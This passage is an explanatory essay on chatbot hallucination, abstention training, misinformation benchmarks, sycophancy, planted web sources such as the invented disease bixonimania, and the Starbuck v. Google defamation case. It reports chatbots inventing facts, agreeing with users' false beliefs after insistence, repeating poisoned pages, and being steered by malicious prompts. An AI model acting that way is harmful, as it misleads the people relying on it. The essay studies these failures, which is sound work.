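Reasoning helps when a model has the necessary facts and needs to work something out, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word to count its letters. It cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The AA-Omniscience scores are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" effort setting in September and 43 at a setting that allows more reasoning. On the benchmark's new version, Fable 5.1's accuracy was 68 percent at maximum effort and 67 percent at the level below. These results suggest that developers can't expect additional effort to add much factual knowledge, though they don't show how the models would do without reasoning, since both were already reasoning at the lower settings.

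Longer reasoning may also discourage abstention. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, 20 sets of questions, many of which models should decline to answer, for example because nobody knows the answer, a necessary detail is missing, or the premise is false. They found that training models to reason made abstention 24 percent worse, a result that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, but the researchers did not think it solved the underlying problem.

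Suppose a taxpayer writes, "My employer withheld $6,200. How much is my refund?" Nobody can answer without knowing how much tax she owes. A model that reasons at length might assume a typical salary, calculate the tax on it correctly and arrive at a refund of $1,300. The answer would look carefully worked out, but it would rest on a made-up salary. Training on math problems could encourage this habit, because nearly every such problem has an answer and graders give no credit for pointing out that information is missing. This explanation is plausible, but the 24 percent figure alone does not establish it.

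Developers also generally charge for the tokens a model writes while reasoning, and the user has to wait for them. For a question about the usual refund time, fetching one IRS page would be cheaper and more reliable.

### Rewards for honest confidence and for "I don't know"

Researchers have also changed what training rewards. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong, and then loses the square of the gap between q and that result. If p is the true chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

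p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Suppose its best guess at a deposit date has a 10 percent chance of being right. If it states 90 percent confidence, its average reward is 0.01 − 0.64 = −0.63. If it states 10 percent, it earns 0.01 on average. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lower the reward equally, which removes the drift towards overconfidence that the adjustable reward in the previous section might allow. The first term grows with p, so the model still earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

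The researchers tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model's expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at about 63 percent and 62 percent. Calibration improved less on tests unlike the training questions, which matters for a general chatbot because its users can ask about anything.

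RLCR alone does not teach a model to abstain. A model trained this way would still name a deposit date, with a stated confidence of 10 percent. The developer then has to display that number, express it in words, or withhold answers whose confidence falls below some threshold.

In 2025, Zhepei Wei and colleagues introduced TruthRL, a training method that gives a model one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and minus one for a false answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring rule to test models. The researchers tried TruthRL on openly available Llama and Qwen models with four sets of factual questions, and reported that it reduced hallucinations by 28.9 percent compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The gains appeared both with and without retrieval.

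TruthRL's reward could also teach a model to decline too often. Suppose the model gets 40 percent of its answers about state taxes right and cannot tell which ones. Each answer earns it 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so it scores higher by refusing every question on the subject, even those it would have answered correctly. A smaller penalty for wrong answers would preserve those correct answers but also allow more false ones.

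Developers of commercial models can change how often a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's. The two had almost the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 55 and 56 percent according to Artificial Analysis. Together these figures imply about 16 fewer false answers per 100 questions. It isn't clear from them which change in training or instructions caused the drop, so it can't be credited to a method such as TruthRL.

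Artificial Analysis has also begun to do roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked of leaderboards. Its overall index of model ability now gives the hallucination rate a separate weight of 5 percent, alongside 10 percent for AA-Omniscience accuracy. Developers who want to rank high on the index therefore have some reason to train models that abstain.

### The right answers that abstention gives up

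If a benchmark records only that a model said "I don't know", it cannot show whether the model could have answered correctly. To find out, testers have to ask the declined questions again and insist on an answer. Suppose the cautious chatbot then gets 10 of its 40 declined questions right and 30 wrong. By declining, it had withheld 10 right answers and 30 false ones from the user. That was worthwhile if a false answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

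A false answer about a payment deadline can easily do more harm than one about the running time of a film, since the taxpayer may owe a penalty. Kalai and colleagues tried a remedy in which the model abstains whenever two answers disagree, but they applied the same rule to every subject.

The harm of declining to answer also depends on how easily the user can find the answer elsewhere. If a chatbot declines to state the usual wait for a refund but sends her to the IRS page, she loses a minute. If it declines to explain a letter from the IRS, she may have to pay an accountant or go without help. And if it declines questions it could answer, she may switch to a chatbot that declines less often and lose the protection of the first one's low error rate.

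### Which gains have reached users

The evidence is strongest for retrieval. In Full Fact's tests of commercial models, publishing a correction helped with some errors but left others in place. The tests did not access ChatGPT through the consumer app.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1 Thinking made a major error in 8.8 percent of responses and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 5.8 percent, a fall of about a third. These prompts are closer to ordinary use than a set of expert questions, but OpenAI was testing its own models and used an AI system with web access to mark the responses. The comparison also reflects every change between the two versions, so it doesn't show the effect of any one remedy.

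The published gains from RLCR and TruthRL come from laboratory tests of openly available models. No published trial appears to have given real users a chatbot trained with either method and counted their mistakes. The good abstention scores on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to consumer apps either, because the test's prompt includes a request to abstain and taxpayers' questions normally don't.

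Growing use can also cancel out a lower error rate. An Adobe poll reported by CBS News found that about 26 percent of people were using AI to file their 2025 tax returns, up from 11 percent a year earlier. If each person asked as many questions as before, the error rate would have to fall by more than half to keep the number of false answers from rising.

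## Telling a model's own error from one a user provoked

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply that reads "The IRS deposited your refund on March 4" does not show where the date came from. The five situations in the table below need different remedies, so anyone investigating a wrong answer has to find out where the false claim came from and, if a person introduced it, whether they knew it was false.

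| Situation | Who introduces the false claim | Who knows it is false | How the March 4 date comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, wrong answer | The model | Nobody | A taxpayer asks whether the IRS has deposited her refund, and the chatbot makes up a date. |
| Sincere question with a false premise | The user | Nobody | She has misread the IRS's tracking tool. She asks why the refund deposited on March 4 is not in her account, and the chatbot blames her bank. |
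| Mistaken belief, pressed | The user | Nobody | The chatbot replies that it cannot see her records. She insists on March 4 until it agrees. |
| Deliberate steering | The user | The user | A man who has had no refund gets the chatbot to write the sentence so that he can post a screenshot. |
| Poisoned sources | A third party | The third party | Scammers publish pages announcing that the IRS paid all early refunds on March 4. She asks a neutral question, and the chatbot repeats the claim. |

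The table has no row for lying about the date, because a wrong answer alone is not evidence of a lie. Only the man with the screenshot was trying to get a false statement. The taxpayer who misread the tracker supplied the wrong date herself, but she asked sincerely, and a good answer would have cast doubt on the date.

### Neutral, leading and malicious prompts

NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, regularly tests chatbots with both neutral questions and ones that invite errors. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims in the news and put each one to a chatbot in three forms, so each chatbot gives 30 answers. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to obtain false text. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if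 it adds a caveat.

In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over that year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given the chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts, which improved some answers but spread falsehoods in others. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28 percent of their answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

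A third of the prompts imitate propagandists, so neither total is the error rate for people who ask sincere questions. A total of 35 percent could come from chatbots that repeated false claims in 5 percent of answers to neutral prompts, 30 percent to leading ones and 70 percent to malicious ones, or from chatbots that did so in 35 percent of answers to each type.

NewsGuard has published separate results for a few products. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports a test of the free version of the French chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test of chatbots that answer aloud on 20 claims.

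| Chatbot | False answers to neutral prompts | To leading prompts | To malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, English | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Le Chat, French | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ChatGPT Voice | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemini Live | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The neutral counts for the two voice products come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The leading counts follow from its totals of 22 percent for ChatGPT and 23 percent for Gemini. The Decoder reports the two malicious figures in reverse. If The Decoder is right, the leading counts would be 2 for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini. Amazon's Alexa+ declined to repeat any of the claims.

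In all four rows, neutral prompts drew the fewest false answers and malicious prompts the most. In the English test of Le Chat, the claim that failed in neutral form also failed in leading form, so five claims failed only when the prompt assumed they were true. If the wording had made no difference, the chance that all five would fail in the leading form rather than the neutral one would have been about 1 in 32. This is reasonable evidence that a false premise caused many of Le Chat's errors.

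The individual rates are much less certain. One failure in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The totals come from some 300 answers, but all the chatbots face the same ten claims, so an unusually hard set raises every chatbot's failure rate. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 20 percent of answers repeated a false claim that month. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025, it would have found an increase of two percentage points rather than a near doubling.

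NewsGuard also benefits commercially from alarming results. It offers to test developers' models, and advertises in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* that this work has reduced failures by two thirds or more. Critics object that its leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users do arrive with assumptions or bad intentions. That justifies testing all three kinds of prompt, but not combining them into one rate, because nobody knows whether a third of real users have bad intentions.

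Readers also need to know whether a NewsGuard figure counts refusals. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to answer, which may well reflect censorship but are not false statements.

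### NPR's test of false premises

The American broadcaster NPR got a more encouraging result in a test it ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time.

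One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Gemini added that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign. A taxpayer who asks when a non-existent payment will arrive needs the same kind of correction.

NPR's result is closer to NewsGuard's than the headlines suggest. About a quarter of the chatbots' answers failed to debunk the story, even though none of the questions imitated a propagandist. But NPR marked strictly, counting an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met only one or two of these conditions as "muddled" and counted them as failures. The test also wasn't independent of NewsGuard, whose researchers helped write the questions and supplied the fact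 checks.

NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare.

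Some failed answers included a correction, but only far down. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. *Le Point* had never reported the story; pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. The question was neutral, but the planted source misled the chatbot.

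### Users who keep insisting

A leading question states a false belief once, but a user who dislikes the answer can repeat the belief, and a sycophantic model may then agree with it. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and gave them to seven models, repeating some up to 50 times in one conversation.

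Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 conversations it switched back and forth, for example rejecting a statement, accepting it and then rejecting it again. Under repetition, the share of responses that affirmed a false statement ranged from 12.3 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about four in 5,000 responses if every statement was repeated 50 times.

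GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the stronger models in the study, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots of autumn 2026. A taxpayer is also unlikely to repeat a bare statement 50 times. She would more likely give a reason, perhaps that her sister's refund came that day. Repetition could also sway a model that has no tendency to please, because a model predicts text that fits what came before, and by the fiftieth repetition the conversation contains little except the false statement.

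The models accepted false statements about obscure subjects more often than those about familiar ones. When the researchers showed four of the models their own wrong responses in new conversations, the models corrected all of them. The models evidently had enough information to reject the statements, so the original conversations must have contributed to the errors.

Newer models have resisted users' mistaken beliefs well on at least one subject, vaccines. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 vaccine myths. In one of the two versions of each question, the user wrote as a convinced believer. Every model rejected every myth in both versions, though the answers to believers were more complex and harder to read.

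Vaccine myths are a fairly easy test because doctors and journalists have published so many rebuttals for models to learn from. The rumoured $1,390 payment is similar, since the IRS publicly denied it. The date of one taxpayer's deposit is more like the obscure statements in the Arizona study. No public document shows whether her claim about the date is right, so the chatbot can avoid endorsing it only by repeating that it cannot see her records.

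### An invented disease and other planted sources

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease to test whether chatbots would repeat it. They called it bixonimania and described it as soreness and darkening around the eyes caused by blue light from screens. They published a blog post about it and then two scholarly-looking papers on a preprint server, a website for research that journals have not yet reviewed.

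The papers that invented bixonimania, a fake eye condition, included deliberate clues that a careful reader could catch. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye conditions. The lead author's university did not exist, and the papers thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Chatbots still presented the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. By 2026, some chatbots were suggesting bixonimania to users who had only listed symptoms.

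The answers about symptoms are the better evidence. "What is bixonimania?" contains a false premise, so a model could invent a plausible description from the name alone. A user who lists symptoms supplies no such premise, and a model is very unlikely to produce that name by chance, so its appearance in an answer shows that the planted text reached the model. Investigators rarely have an invented word to trace. If a chatbot tells a taxpayer that her refund went out on March 4, the date could come from a planted page, or the model could have made it up.

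No genuine page about bixonimania existed to contradict the fakes, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could plant a claim about a subject that reliable pages already cover. In a working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones sparse, NPR reports. New information can also correct the answers. Several AI systems began to answer correctly after *Nature* published a news article about bixonimania in April 2026. By then the hoax had also misled people, as the medical journal *Cureus* had published, and later retracted, a paper that cited one of the fake preprints.

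Propagandists plant material on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard. *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* notes that the sites have few human readers, and that some researchers think they are meant to influence language models while others think they are meant to show off Russia's reach.

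Le Chat passed false claims from planted pages on to users. When asked about a typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, which had not happened, it repeated the claim and cited a site in the Pravda network. It also confirmed a false story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news outlet. Blachez found that the outlet's web address was one day older than the article. The Merz story was the only claim Le Chat repeated in answer to a neutral English prompt, and that error came at least partly from a planted page.

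### *Starbuck v. Google*

The two sides in a lawsuit over a chatbot's false statements may disagree about whether the user provoked those statements. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation in October 2025 and asked for $15 million. He alleges that Google's AI products falsely described him as a criminal and a sexual abuser, among other things.

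Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Adams (2026) lists 22 statements that Google's products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck says he had complained since 2023, first in public posts tagging Google executives and then in two letters that reached Google's legal department shortly before the first of the 22 statements.

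Google's spokesperson replied on the day of the suit that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that Google had addressed them in 2023. That does not fit the 22 statements, which all date from 2025. Google also reportedly said that creative prompting can make a chatbot say misleading things. This is true in general, as NewsGuard's malicious prompts show, but it does not establish how Starbuck obtained these statements.

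In court, Google made a narrower argument about prompting. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated two admissions, one of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and one that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google asked the judge to disregard the first as the product of manipulative inputs. It called the second unreliable, arguing that Starbuck could hardly accuse the AI of constantly misrepresenting him and then rely on its statements about itself.

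Adams declined to reject either admission at this stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that in Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is conceivable, a lower bar than the plausibility that US federal courts require. Adams had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true, and found only that it was possible the AI had access to the number of users and reported it correctly.

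Both admissions are weak evidence. A language model does not learn from its training text how many people will later receive a given answer, so unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage records, the seven-digit figure is as baseless as an invented deposit date, even though it looks like a measurement. The admission of alleged bias is also doubtful, because a user who asks a chatbot whether its makers built it to harm him has put the accusation into the question, and a sycophantic model may agree. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes the supposed confession as the suit's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice.

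As a public figure, Starbuck must prove actual malice under American defamation law, which means showing that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His letters may be better evidence of that than anything the chatbot wrote, depending on what they contained and who read them. Google also argues that it warned users about errors, and cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for the maker of ChatGPT. Adams treated that case as different because the Georgia court had evidence about the warnings and what the reader had seen, and she did not.

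The judge's opinion gives the date of each statement but not the question that produced it, so readers cannot tell which of the five situations each statement belongs to. If true, some of the allegations would be evidence against deliberate steering. Two people allegedly approached Starbuck because a Google AI product had given them false information about him, and he had no control over what they typed. But he has not named them, and his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them could become a problem. The claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appears on four dates, which suggests more than a chance error. This repetition would be much weaker evidence if all four answers came from one user's account and the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

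The wording of the prompt also matters for one output that is not among the 22 statements. Claims Journal (2026) mentions that Bard offered arguments for Starbuck's execution, and Adams's opinion adds that it did so "when asked". An argument that a user requests may be vile, but it is different evidence from an accusation made in answer to "Who is Robby Starbuck?"

The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. Google's logs could show what users asked and who received the answers. The number of outside readers also matters legally, because a false statement that only Starbuck saw would not be defamation.

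### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

An investigator can learn a good deal without access to a company's logs. Suppose a taxpayer complains that a chatbot told her the IRS had deposited her refund on March 4. The investigator should first read the whole conversation, including any uploaded files, saved instructions and details carried over from earlier chats. If March 4 first appears in one of her messages, she introduced it. If she asked for a sample letter or a story, the reply may not be an error. The investigator should also record the date of the conversation, the product and the model version, and save any cited pages before they change.

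The next test is to ask the same product a neutral question, "Has the IRS deposited my refund?", in a new chat, preferably from another account. If the chatbot gives a deposit date again, her wording was not necessary for the error. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because her wording may have caused the error or the chatbot may have answered differently by chance. NewsGuard adds that retests can differ because fact-checkers have since published corrections, the company has updated its system, or the users differ in location, language or subscription.

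Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington told NPR that asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question and look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. This is good advice for a reader, but it is a poor way to trace an error because the request implies that something was wrong with the first answer and leaves the original conversation in place.

Repeating the neutral question in new chats makes an occasional error harder to miss. If the chatbot makes up a deposit date one time in ten, there is about a 35 percent chance that ten chats will all be free of the error. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes 29 chats. As with semantic entropy, the spread of the wrong answers is also useful. If the wrong date is March 4 every time, that suggests a common source rather than invention.

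The investigator can then change only the premise. Suppose the chatbot gives a deposit date in 2 of 20 new chats when the question is neutral, and in 12 of 20 when the user assumes that the deposit has happened. The premise then accounts for roughly ten of the twelve errors, although the test can't identify which ones. Testing the opposite premise helps to identify sycophancy, because a chatbot that also agrees with users who say the IRS has not sent the refund is following the user in both cases. Further chats in which the user objects to a correct first answer would measure the effect of insisting.

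Checking a chatbot's sources can show whether it repeated a planted or outdated claim or invented one. The investigator should open each cited page, check whether it contains the claim, and find out who published it and when. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. If the page does contain the claim, repeating the test with web search switched off shows whether the error depends on retrieval. An error that persists could still come from a false page in the training text, which an outsider usually cannot inspect.

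Even careful tests may not point to a single cause. Suppose a worker has seen a viral post and asks when his $1,390 IRS deposit will arrive. His question puts the rumour's own words into the chatbot's search, which returns articles from content farms, and the chatbot gives him a date. The investigator runs 20 new chats under each of four conditions:

| | Web search off | Web search on |
|---|---|---|
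| Neutral question | 0 false answers | 3 false answers |
| Question that assumes the payment | 4 false answers | 15 false answers |

The user's false premise alone produces four errors and the false web pages alone produce three, but together they produce fifteen. At least eight of the fifteen errors therefore depend on both, and any split of the blame for those eight between the user and the websites would be arbitrary.
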